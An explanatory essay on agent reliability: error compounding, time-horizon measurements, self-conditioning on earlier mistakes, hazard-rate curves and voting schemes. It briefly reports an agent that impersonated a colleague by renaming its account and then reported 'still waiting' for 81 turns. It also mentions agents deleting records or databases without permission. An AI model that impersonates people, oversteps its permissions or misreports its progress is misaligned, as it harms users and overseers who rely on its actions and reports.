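# Do AI agents make fewer errors as they improve, and how long can they safely run between human checks?

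## Why do errors limit how long an agent can be left alone?

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses again. The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool, or when something outside the loop stops it. Programmers were the first to adopt agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions it sampled.

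An agent can take hundreds of actions before anyone checks its work, so an early mistake can affect much of what follows. How long it can safely run alone depends on how often it makes mistakes and what happens after it makes them.

### One bug fix and the terms it needs

Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives an example in which Claude fixes a bug in some login code. Claude runs the tests and sees three failures, reads the relevant files, edits one of them, and reruns the tests, which now pass. It then reports that it has finished. The task takes four passes through the loop, and a person could review all of it in a minute.

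Some bugs are harder to trace. Each week, an online shop charges a few customers twice, nobody knows why, and the agent needs sixty passes to find and fix the cause. Each pass, in which the model acts and receives the result, is a *step*. The sixty steps between the programmer's request and her next input form an *uninterrupted run*, which can be measured in steps or clock time. If her software halts the agent after forty steps, forty is the *turn limit*. In a *human check*, she reads the changes and decides whether to accept them, correct them or stop the work.

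An *error* is a wrong action, belief or state during the run. For example, the agent might misread a log at step 15 and conclude that the double charges come from the customer's browser. If it corrects this after a test at step 22, it has recovered by itself and lost seven steps. If it never corrects the mistake and the shop keeps charging people twice, the run ends in *failure*. A run also fails if the agent fixes the bug but deletes payment records it had no permission to touch. *Drift* is a more gradual departure from the task. By step 45 the agent may be reorganizing code that has nothing to do with payments, even though each step seemed to follow sensibly from the last.

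*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar distinction between error and failure from older work on dependable computers, and retells a run that shows why it matters. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" instead of looking him up, sent the question to somebody else, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting. The run lasted 22 minutes and included 98 actions, but the agent's only effects outside itself were the changed account name and the misdirected message. Someone who checked after twenty steps would probably have found it already stuck.

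The word "turn" is used in two senses. Anthropic defines it for developers as "one round trip inside the loop", which is one step, and GitHub's *The agent loop* likewise equates each pass with a single call to the model. But Anthropic's usage study uses "turn" for the whole period from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, another study of coding agents, also divides turns by human input. A turn in this second sense could contain all sixty steps of the bug fix. The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds. The news site The Decoder reported this as 45 seconds "per work step", which a reader could easily have taken for the length of one action.

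Turn limits in agent software cap how many times the model can choose what to do, but they don't limit the damage from each choice. An agent with a limit of forty can still delete a database in a single step. In the toolkit documented in Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent*, the program checks the limit at the start of each pass, so any tools the model has just called finish running first. TanStack's documentation for *maxIterations*, the equivalent setting in another toolkit, warns that one pass can include many parallel tool calls.

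### The compounding argument

Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of earlier steps, and the agent can never repair a wrong step. The run then succeeds only if every step does, so a run of two steps succeeds with probability *p* × *p*, and a run of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Chance that one step goes right | 60 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 55% | 37% | 0.004% |
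| 0.999 | 94% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.4% | 99% | 90% |

On these assumptions, an agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right fails the sixty-step bug fix almost half the time. Under the same formula, small improvements in *p* allow much longer runs. An agent is more likely than not to succeed on tasks of up to 68 steps at an error rate of 1% per step, 138 steps at 0.5%, and 692 steps at 0.1%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can run at the same odds of success.

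When *p* is 0.99, an agent has a 37% chance of finishing a hundred-step job without an error, but an 82% chance of finishing the first twenty steps without one. If a person checks the work every twenty steps and catches any errors, each new stretch starts from sound work, and one mistake spoils at most twenty steps.

The best-known use of this argument against language models comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then chief AI scientist at Meta. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) applied it to tokens, the words or word fragments that a model produces in sequence. He let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so that an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. He concluded that such models "are doomed" and that only a major redesign would fix them. In a thread of tweets reproduced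 on a Japanese notebook page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he conceded that training can reduce *e* but held that it cannot eliminate the problem.

LeCun was more careful in conversation, calling the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Fridman asked whether models might be pulled back towards the truth, since their training text presumably contains a lot of it. LeCun said no. He argued that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people tend to ask, but the space of possible prompts is so large that training covers only a tiny part of it, and a model can produce nonsense on the rest. This may well be right, but it makes error depend on how unfamiliar the input is, whereas the formula makes it depend on length. By September 2025, when LeCun gave a version of the talk at New York University, the slide included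 the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land, a trade site for marketers.

The meaning of *e* is also ambiguous, because a model can write a false line, notice it, and still reach the right result. If "leaving the set of correct answers" means writing anything false, *e* may be fairly large, but the model can often recover. If it means passing the point from which no good ending is possible, leaving is fatal by definition, but *e* could be tiny, and counting visible mistakes would not measure it. The bleak conclusion depends on *e* being large, as in the first reading, and on errors being fatal, as in the second. Miranda (2026) similarly argues in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is fine and that the open question is whether real systems, especially those with a program that verifies their output, make independent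 errors that they cannot recover from.

Agent steps differ from the tokens of one long answer because after each step the agent receives something it did not write, such as a failing test or a missing-file error, which can help it find its mistakes. Steps also act on the world, and some, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. In Anthropic's usage study, only 0.8% of agent actions appeared to be irreversible, but Claude itself made that classification from limited context, and a small share of a large number of actions can still be many actions.

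### Where the formula could be wrong

The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors at different steps are independent, and that errors are never repaired. Whether better models can run much longer without a check depends on how far each assumption holds for real agents.

The error rate is unlikely to be constant across the steps of the bug fix. An agent almost never fails to open a file, but it often gets wrong why customers pay twice. Wang and colleagues examined where 95 failed runs first went wrong, in six systems in which several agents work together. The median failure began only 18% of the way through the run. If errors were rare and equally likely at every step, the median would be near the middle. This only suggests that the rate varies, because a high constant rate would also make the first fatal error come early, and a language model did the annotation. Wang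 and colleagues also point out that errors lengthen runs, since repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. This can be part of the reason long runs look error-prone.

The assumption that errors occur independently at each step holds up less well. METR, a research organization, tests agents on tasks it has timed with human professionals. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If every attempt had an even chance of success, all six would succeed on about one task in 64. The pairing of agent and task therefore decides much of the outcome before the run starts, and bad luck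 at each step explains less.

Suppose an agent never errs on half of all jobs and errs at 2% of steps on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but its chance of completing a hundred steps without an error, averaged over all jobs, is 57%, compared with 37% if it erred at 1% of steps on every job. However, the person delegating may not know which kind of job she has handed over.

How often an agent repairs its own errors may matter most. Suppose an agent errs at 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten errors before they do harm. Its rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing a hundred steps rises from 37% to 90%. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. But their sample excluded runs in which the agent caught its mistake and finished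 the job, so we cannot use these figures to estimate how often agents repair their errors in general.

### What a time horizon measures

Much of the evidence on how agents improve is reported as a *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure at METR. The researchers paid skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long successful attempts took. The tasks ranged from picking out a shell script in a list of four files (three seconds), to writing a program to convert data from one format to another (56 minutes), to speeding up a financial testing tool with specialized graphics-chip code (eight hours). They then gave the same tasks to agents and fitted a curve for each agent, relating its probability of success to the time people needed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human task time at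 which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and was roughly one-fifth as long.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, measured by how long they take people. METR explicitly rejects the common reading that the agent can work alone for two hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A series of short tasks also doesn't count as a long one, so METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Anthropic compared METR's estimate for its Claude Opus 4.5 model, nearly five hours, with its own records, where even the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted work was about 42 minutes, but warned that the two numbers are not directly comparable. METR's estimate measures difficulty under test conditions, while Anthropic's records measure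 elapsed time among real users, who interrupt.

The error rate per step also can't be inferred from a horizon. A horizon could lengthen because agents make fewer errors, repair more of them, or need fewer steps for the same job. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth they saw mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Their explanation combines the first two causes.

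### Two claims

People who expect agents to run for longer and longer between human checks usually claim both that errors per step fall as models improve and that people can therefore check less often. In some places, people are already checking less. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session with the company's coding agent fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This shows that staff at the company that builds the agent chose to intervene less, but not whether they were right to.

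Even if the formula is right, the second claim does not follow directly from the first. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and the user lets the agent run for 1,000 steps instead of 100, the chance of a run without errors stays at 37%. She is as likely as before to come back to a failed run, and she then has ten times as many steps to search for the error.

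## Do more capable models make fewer errors per step?

On simple tasks where researchers can grade every step, larger models usually make fewer errors per step. There is much less evidence for agents doing real work, partly because their steps are hard to grade. In the double-charging bug fix, for example, step 15 has no answer key, and opening one more file could be a waste or a sensible precaution. A rising success rate doesn't prove that agents make fewer errors per step either, since they could be correcting more of their errors or taking fewer steps. The clearest measurements therefore come from artificial tasks with one right answer at every step.

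### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models fail at long tasks because they can't work out what to do or because they make mistakes while doing it. Other researchers had found that models which solve short puzzles fail on longer versions, and had blamed a limit on reasoning. But those models followed the right plan for many steps before they went wrong, which looked more like mistakes in carrying it out. Sinha and colleagues therefore gave each model the plan and all the knowledge it needed, so that it only had to carry the plan out.

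The task is to keep a running total. The model first receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each later message names one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the total, and reply with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57. Each message and its reply correspond to one step of an agent, except that no tool result comes back to expose a mistake.

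Sinha and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Every model except the two smallest got the first step right every time. Qwen3-32B did best, but even its chance of a run without mistakes fell below 50% within 15 steps. Larger models went clearly longer without mistakes than smaller ones, and the advantage of size did not seem to shrink, although the researchers chose not to fit a law to so few sizes, at most four per family.

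Five of these models scored 100% on the first step, so a single-step test would have ranked them as equals. They differed only over a longer run. Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts separately. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers they had just received. When they had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly, their accuracy fell slowly, and when they also had to look up each number, it fell much faster. The models became unreliable when they had to keep track of a changing value while doing something else.

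### How run length depends on the error rate

Sinha and colleagues turn the compounding argument around to ask how long a run can be for a given chance of success. Let *s* be the chance of success required and *H* the number of steps at which the chance of a run without errors has fallen to *s*. With a constant chance *p* of getting each step right and no repair of errors, *p*ᴴ = *s*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *H* ln *p* = ln *s*, and so

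*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

| Chance that one step goes right | *H* at 50% success | *H* at 80% success | *H* at 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 51 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 513 |

The per-step success rate rises by 0.9 percentage points from the first row to the second and by 0.09 from the second to the third, and each gain makes the run ten times as long. When *p* is close to 1, ln *p* is very nearly −(1 − *p*), the negative of the error rate, so at 50% success *H* is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine errors in ten. Going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty and lengthens the run by about 3%.

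The same absolute gain in accuracy also lengthens runs more when a model is already closer to 100%. An extra 0.01 percentage points adds less than one step to the 50% run length at 99% accuracy, and about 77 steps at 99.9%. Scores on short tests can therefore level off near the top while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to. Kwa's group at METR found that time horizons doubled every seven months. For run length to double at that rate, the error rate has to halve every seven months, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%, and each halving adds fewer points to the test score than the one before.

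This is a good reason not to take a flat test score as a sign that progress has stopped. But the formula only converts an error rate into a run length, so it gives no reason to expect error rates to keep falling. Halving the remaining errors could get harder each time, even if it barely changes the test score.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured error rates per step directly, using four sizes of Qwen3 that again answered without reasoning first. Each model processed a ledger of 400 records, and for each record it had to copy a code, add two numbers, increase a counter by one, and flag the code if it had appeared before. From step 173 onwards, the chance of a first mistake in recognizing repeated codes was 1.3% per step for the model with 8 billion parameters, 0.16% for the one with 14 billion, and 0.046% for the one with 32 billion. If those rates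 stayed constant and this were the only kind of error, the 50% run lengths would be about 53, 430 and 1,500 steps.

The last figure is uncertain, because the largest model made only two such errors and Serval could not statistically distinguish it from the 14-billion model. The evidence for a gap between the 8-billion and 14-billion models is much stronger. But size didn't reduce every kind of error. The 8-billion and 14-billion models never lost count, while the 32-billion model lost count in two of its twenty runs, contrary to Serval's prediction.

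### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula does not fit Sinha and colleagues' own results well. Qwen3-32B's chance of success had fallen to 50% by step 15. At a constant error rate, it would have had to get at least 4.5% of steps wrong, including about 4.5% of first steps. But it got every first step right, so its error rate must have risen.

The researchers counted a step as correct if the new total followed from the model's previous total, even if that previous total was wrong, so a single early slip could not make every later step count as an error. Accuracy fell over the run by this measure too. They considered two explanations. The model might do worse simply because its context, the text it reads before answering, had grown longer, or because that text now contained its own mistakes.

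To separate the effect of a long context from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers wrote the conversation history themselves. They filled it with invented answers in the model's usual format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured how often the model got step 100 right. With no errors in the history, any drop in accuracy since the first step must come from the length of the context. If accuracy drops further as the share of wrong answers rises, with the length unchanged, the errors must be causing the further drop.

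With a clean history, the models were somewhat less accurate at step 100 than at step 1. They also did worse the more errors the researchers planted in the history, an effect the researchers called *self-conditioning*. They suggest it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with more of them.

When given a history without errors, the larger models did better at step 100, and three very large ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all above 200 billion parameters) were almost perfect. But these three also lost accuracy as the share of planted errors in the history increased. Greater size makes a model less likely to make the first mistake but doesn't protect it from the effect of mistakes already in its context.

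This would be hard to show from ordinary agent runs. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after one edit had failed. Self-conditioning could explain the drop, but so could difficult edits tending to fail more than once. Planting errors in the history removes this ambiguity, because the next sum is equally hard with or without them.

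Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something like it occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). They warned that whether a given step was correct on these tests is a matter of opinion.

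### What changes when a model reasons first

The results so far come from models that had to answer immediately. Many recent models have learned to write out their reasoning before they answer through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. When the researchers turned on this reasoning in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at step 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

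They offered two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Or deleting the reasoning from earlier steps, as the software did, may have helped by making the model work out each new step afresh. Gemma 3 models told to think step by step still did worse after a history of errors, so that instruction alone was not enough.

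Reasoning also let models do far more within one reply. In another test, the researchers increased the number of words in a single message to find the most a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning, could not manage two words, while R1, the reasoning version, managed about 200. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 1,000.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* weakened its claim about reasoning between versions. The 2025 abstract said that recent thinking models "do not self-condition", and the main text said that thinking fixes the problem. The ICLR 2026 abstract says only that thinking "mitigates" it. The paper also changed its description of the small models' single-step accuracy from 100% to "near-perfect".

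The weaker wording seems right, since the original result came from one family of models doing one kind of sum. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested reasoning models on harder problems, first without errors in the context, then with errors and an external signal that there were errors. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 66% to 25%, and that of Qwen3-32B fell from 65% to 49%. Nemotron-32B lost only seven points, and a few scores on other tests rose. A running total may be an unusually easy case because each step needs only the previous total and one number from the dictionary, whereas tracing a payment bug also depends on what the agent concluded twenty steps earlier.

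### Repeating a call that has just failed

When an agent's tool call fails, most software adds the call and the error message to the model's context and lets the model try again. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether this makes the model less likely to repeat the call, using six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

After a call failed, the models were more likely to repeat it. Gumaan compared the probabilities they gave to four possible next actions, one of which was the failing call. On average, that call's share rose from 6% before the models had tried it to 54% afterwards. If the software always took the model's most likely output, the model would write that exact call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

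Gumaan then varied the message that followed the call. One version reported the error, and another confirmed only that the software had recorded the call. The neutral version produced 83% of the effect, so most of the harm came from having the text of the call in the context, where the model could copy it, rather than from the error message's content. This resembles self-conditioning, but here the model repeats one mistake instead of becoming less accurate in general.

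Within a model family, the effect shrinks as models get larger. Among the SmolLM2 models, exact repeats fell from 43% at 135 million parameters to 41% at 360 million and 27% at 1.7 billion. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate, which ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out. The largest model in the study has about a twentieth as many parameters as Qwen3-32B. These results show that models don't always correct a failed call after seeing an error message, but not how often a frontier model would repeat one.

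### Measurements on the models of 2026

Few direct measurements of errors per step exist for the frontier models of 2026, and they count different things. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, reports the share of steps on which a tool call failed to execute. Across fifteen models, this share ranged from 0.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.6% for OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5's rate was 0.9%, slightly higher than the 0.7% of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. These results show no sign that newer or stronger models make fewer failed calls.

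But failed calls are a poor measure of the errors that matter when people delegate work to an agent. An agent can delete the wrong file with a call that succeeds, and a call that fails because a file doesn't exist may still give the agent useful information.

*OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) used a broader count, which included reasoning errors, on scientific tasks. Over 124 runs each, Claude Opus 4.6 made 462 errors and GPT-5.4 made 61. Both took about four steps per run, so Opus 4.6 made roughly 0.9 errors per step and GPT-5.4 made roughly 0.14. Yet Opus 4.6 completed 84% of its tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 89%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If such errors usually made a run fail, Opus 4.6 would have completed very few tasks. Two-thirds of its errors were misuses of tools, which accounted for most of the gap in errors between the two models and apparently did little harm to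 the results.

Inferring an error rate from the results of whole runs is also risky. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), agents carry out long chains of requests to other software, and GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when it attempted each one separately. If segments failed independently, it would complete about 35% of twenty-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Working backwards from 72.7% and assuming independence gives a failure rate of 1.6% per segment, when the measured rate is 5.1%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, since a long chain can pass without meeting every check applied to the separate segments, and part of it may be real competence.

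A better comparison would keep the tasks and software fixed and change only the model. *Omanic* (2026) does this with questions that require several linked facts, and plots step-by-step error rates for models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Each link in these questions has a known answer, unlike the steps in a long agent run. Frontier agents plausibly now make fewer errors per step, given the results on smaller models and the growth in the tasks agents can finish, but this is still mostly an inference.

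### How much of the gain comes from the software

How often a model proposes a wrong action is easy to confuse with how often a wrong action gets past the tests, retries or votes that the surrounding software applies. The second rate can fall a lot while the first stays the same.

The most extreme example is MAKER, a system Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues present in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). It solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, which got about one move in a thousand wrong. At that rate, a single run has practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

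MAKER calls the model separately for every move. Each call contains a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The software discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, because the researchers had noticed that confused replies tended to have these faults. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then moves on to the next move.

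Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that all the wrong votes go to the same alternative. The chance that the correct answer gets *k* votes ahead first is then

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If the model is right 99.9% of the time (*p* = 0.999) and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, giving a 99.9% chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error. The actual run finished with no errors. If the model were wrong 1% of the time, a lead of three would give only about a one-in-three chance of a perfect run, but a lead of four would raise that to 99%. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so reliability takes a modest number of calls, at least three per move and slightly more for much longer tasks.

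Voting and discarding removed the model's errors without any improvement in the model, and the short, fresh context for each move kept out any long history of its mistakes. Voting also works only if the votes fail independently. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, GPT-4.1 mini got no step wrong both times, which is encouraging. During the full puzzle, however, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, and without the rule for discarding odd replies, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict.

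MAKER depends on conditions that few jobs meet. The strategy was known in advance, each position had one correct move, and the software could compare votes exactly. The payment bug has more than one correct fix, and two good edits will rarely match word for word, so their votes can't be compared exactly. If most samples misread the log in the same way, the misreading would win the vote. Sinha and colleagues tried voting on their running totals and found only a slight benefit, so voting isn't a general remedy even for simple sums.

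Other changes to the software have had equally uneven results. Sinha and colleagues lengthened runs by showing the model only its most recent answers, which works because the running total depends on nothing older. When they asked models to recheck the whole sum at each step, some improved at first and then ran out of context, while others made new mistakes while checking. Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, which made the 8-billion-parameter model lose count in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. Adding a reminder of the correct count before each record eliminated the counting errors, but the reminder came from a program that already had the correct count.

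Gumaan let one small model choose its own actions on 24 office tasks. About 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of an earlier failure. Blocking the model from writing a failed call again cut this to 8%, but the share of tasks it completed stayed at 42%. When the software instead deleted failed calls from the context, repeats rose to 80%. The model's output had no randomness, so returning it to the same context led it to make the same mistake.

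If a programmer leaves her agent alone for sixty steps, only the uncorrected errors matter to her, not which part of the system corrected the rest. But improvements from the software around the model carry over only to work where that software can detect mistakes. A test suite will catch a misspelled function name within a step or two, though the same tests may all pass even if the code charges a shop's customers twice.

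## Does the risk of failure rise or fall as a run goes on?

On METR's tasks, agents do better on long jobs than they would if every extra minute of work carried the same risk of failure. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern even if no agent became less likely to fail as it worked. METR's data therefore can't establish the conclusion, drawn by some researchers, that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it keeps going. The data show how results differ between short and long tasks, but not when in a run an agent went wrong.

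The dispute is over the *hazard rate*, the chance that an agent fails in the next step or minute given that it has not failed so far. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent that has worked correctly for an hour is as likely to fail in the next ten minutes as one that has just started. If it falls, the risk is highest early in the run. If it rises, success on short jobs makes an agent look more dependable than it will be on long ones.

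### One failure rate for the whole task

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest model in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He took the results that Kwa and colleagues had published for 170 tasks and supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of the time a person would need. Its chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

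*S*(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*),

where λ is the hazard rate. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so an agent's 50% time horizon would be its half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

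If the constant-hazard model is right, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The model also explained why the two horizons had doubled at about the same pace, since halving the hazard doubles both. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

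The constant-hazard model fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would give them about a 6% chance on a twelve-hour task, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed parts of a task. He also pointed out that the human curve combined people of different ability, which could slow its decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

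### A hazard that falls with length

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard change over time:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(λ*t*)^κ).

Here λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and κ (kappa) determines how the hazard changes. When κ is 1, the formula reduces to Ord's. The hazard rises if κ is above 1, as it does for car parts that wear out, and falls if κ is below 1, as it does for newborns, who are most at risk early on. With a κ of 0.6, each doubling of *t* cuts the hazard by about 24%.

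Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, which means the hazard falls as a run goes on. κ was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. λ fell as models improved, so newer models fail less often at every length. But κ had no relation to model size, and the hazard of newer models does not fall more steeply with length than that of older ones. Hamilton suggests that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while a model keeps a higher background rate of random failure throughout. He was cautious about this because he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data, and because length and difficulty are almost the same thing in METR's tasks.

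In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant hazard as his starting assumption because κ was significantly below 1 for every model in the analysis. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter can always fit at least as well as a simpler one.

Claude Opus 4.5 still puzzled Ord. Its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average, which implies an unusually flat curve, so he had expected its κ to be close to the human value. Hamilton's estimate instead gave it a κ like that of other agents and a λ like that of people. Ord suspected noise. An error in METR's fitting procedure may also have contributed. METR (2026) explained in March that until the start of that month its procedure had penalized steep slopes, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened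 80% horizons generally. Ord had noticed this same combination in Opus 4.5. Hamilton fitted his own curves, which may be why they didn't show this pattern.

METR's own curve comes from the theory of exams, where a student's chance of answering a question depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. METR takes the logarithm of human task time as the difficulty, which gives

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

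where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope at roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length. This means that each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and it corresponds to a β of 0.87 in the formula. METR didn't intend this as a description of agents failing over time. But read as one, with β below 1, it also implies a hazard that falls with length.

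### What the three curves imply at 99%

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, about METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, how long a task can it complete 99% of the time?

Suppose an agent succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, it would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of 12 hours × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or 12 hours × 0.0145, which is about 10 minutes. With the logistic curve, the odds of success have to rise from 1:1 to 99:1, and each halving of the task length multiplies them by 1.8. That takes 7.7 halvings, which divide 12 hours by about 200 and leave 3.6 minutes. With a Weibull curve and a κ of 0.6, the ratio of 0.0145 has to be raised to the power 1/0.6, which gives 0.00086, and multiplying 12 hours by this gives 37 seconds.

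| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 52 min | 10 min | 62 s | 6% |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 per doubling | 2 h 25 min | 3.6 min | 15 s | 23% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 37 s | 0.8 s | 20% |

All times here are how long the tasks take humans. The three curves all pass through 50% at 12 hours, so a falling hazard raises the chance of success on longer tasks and lowers it on shorter ones. Since high reliability is only possible on short tasks, a falling hazard makes it harder to achieve.

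Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the logistic's. With the values used here, it is about one-sixth, and the ratio falls to one-nineteenth only at 99.9%. The ratio depends on the slopes, which vary between models. METR's March figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, shorter than any in the table, because the model's slope is flatter than average. A logistic curve with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes has a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, less than a tenth of the figure for a logistic curve with the average slope.

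### Why the data cannot choose between them

The logistic and Weibull curves are nearly identical between success rates of about 20% and 80%, where METR has most of its information. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven others. A combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic.

In March, METR tested the curves differently. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well the curve predicted results on the missing family. A logistic curve with a single slope for all models did best, and the Weibull and several other curves did almost as well. That a single slope worked best is consistent with Hamilton's finding that models' curves differ in scale but hardly at all in shape.

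Testing agents on very easy tasks would help show which curve is right. For the agent with a 12-hour horizon, the constant hazard predicts about one failure per thousand one-minute tasks, the logistic three, and the Weibull thirteen. Several hundred varied one-minute tasks could begin to distinguish the logistic from the Weibull in this example. But METR's whole suite has about 230 tasks, which range from one second to more than 20 hours. The suite has also had few tasks in the range that the best models had reached in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 between one and four hours long.

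The number of tasks needed to tell the curves apart grows quickly as agents become more reliable. If an agent fails one easy task in ten thousand, a set of a thousand will probably contain no failures, whichever curve is right. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at failure rates this low would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks, preferably independent of one another. Even then, he notes, behaviour on very short tasks might not carry over to long ones.

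METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

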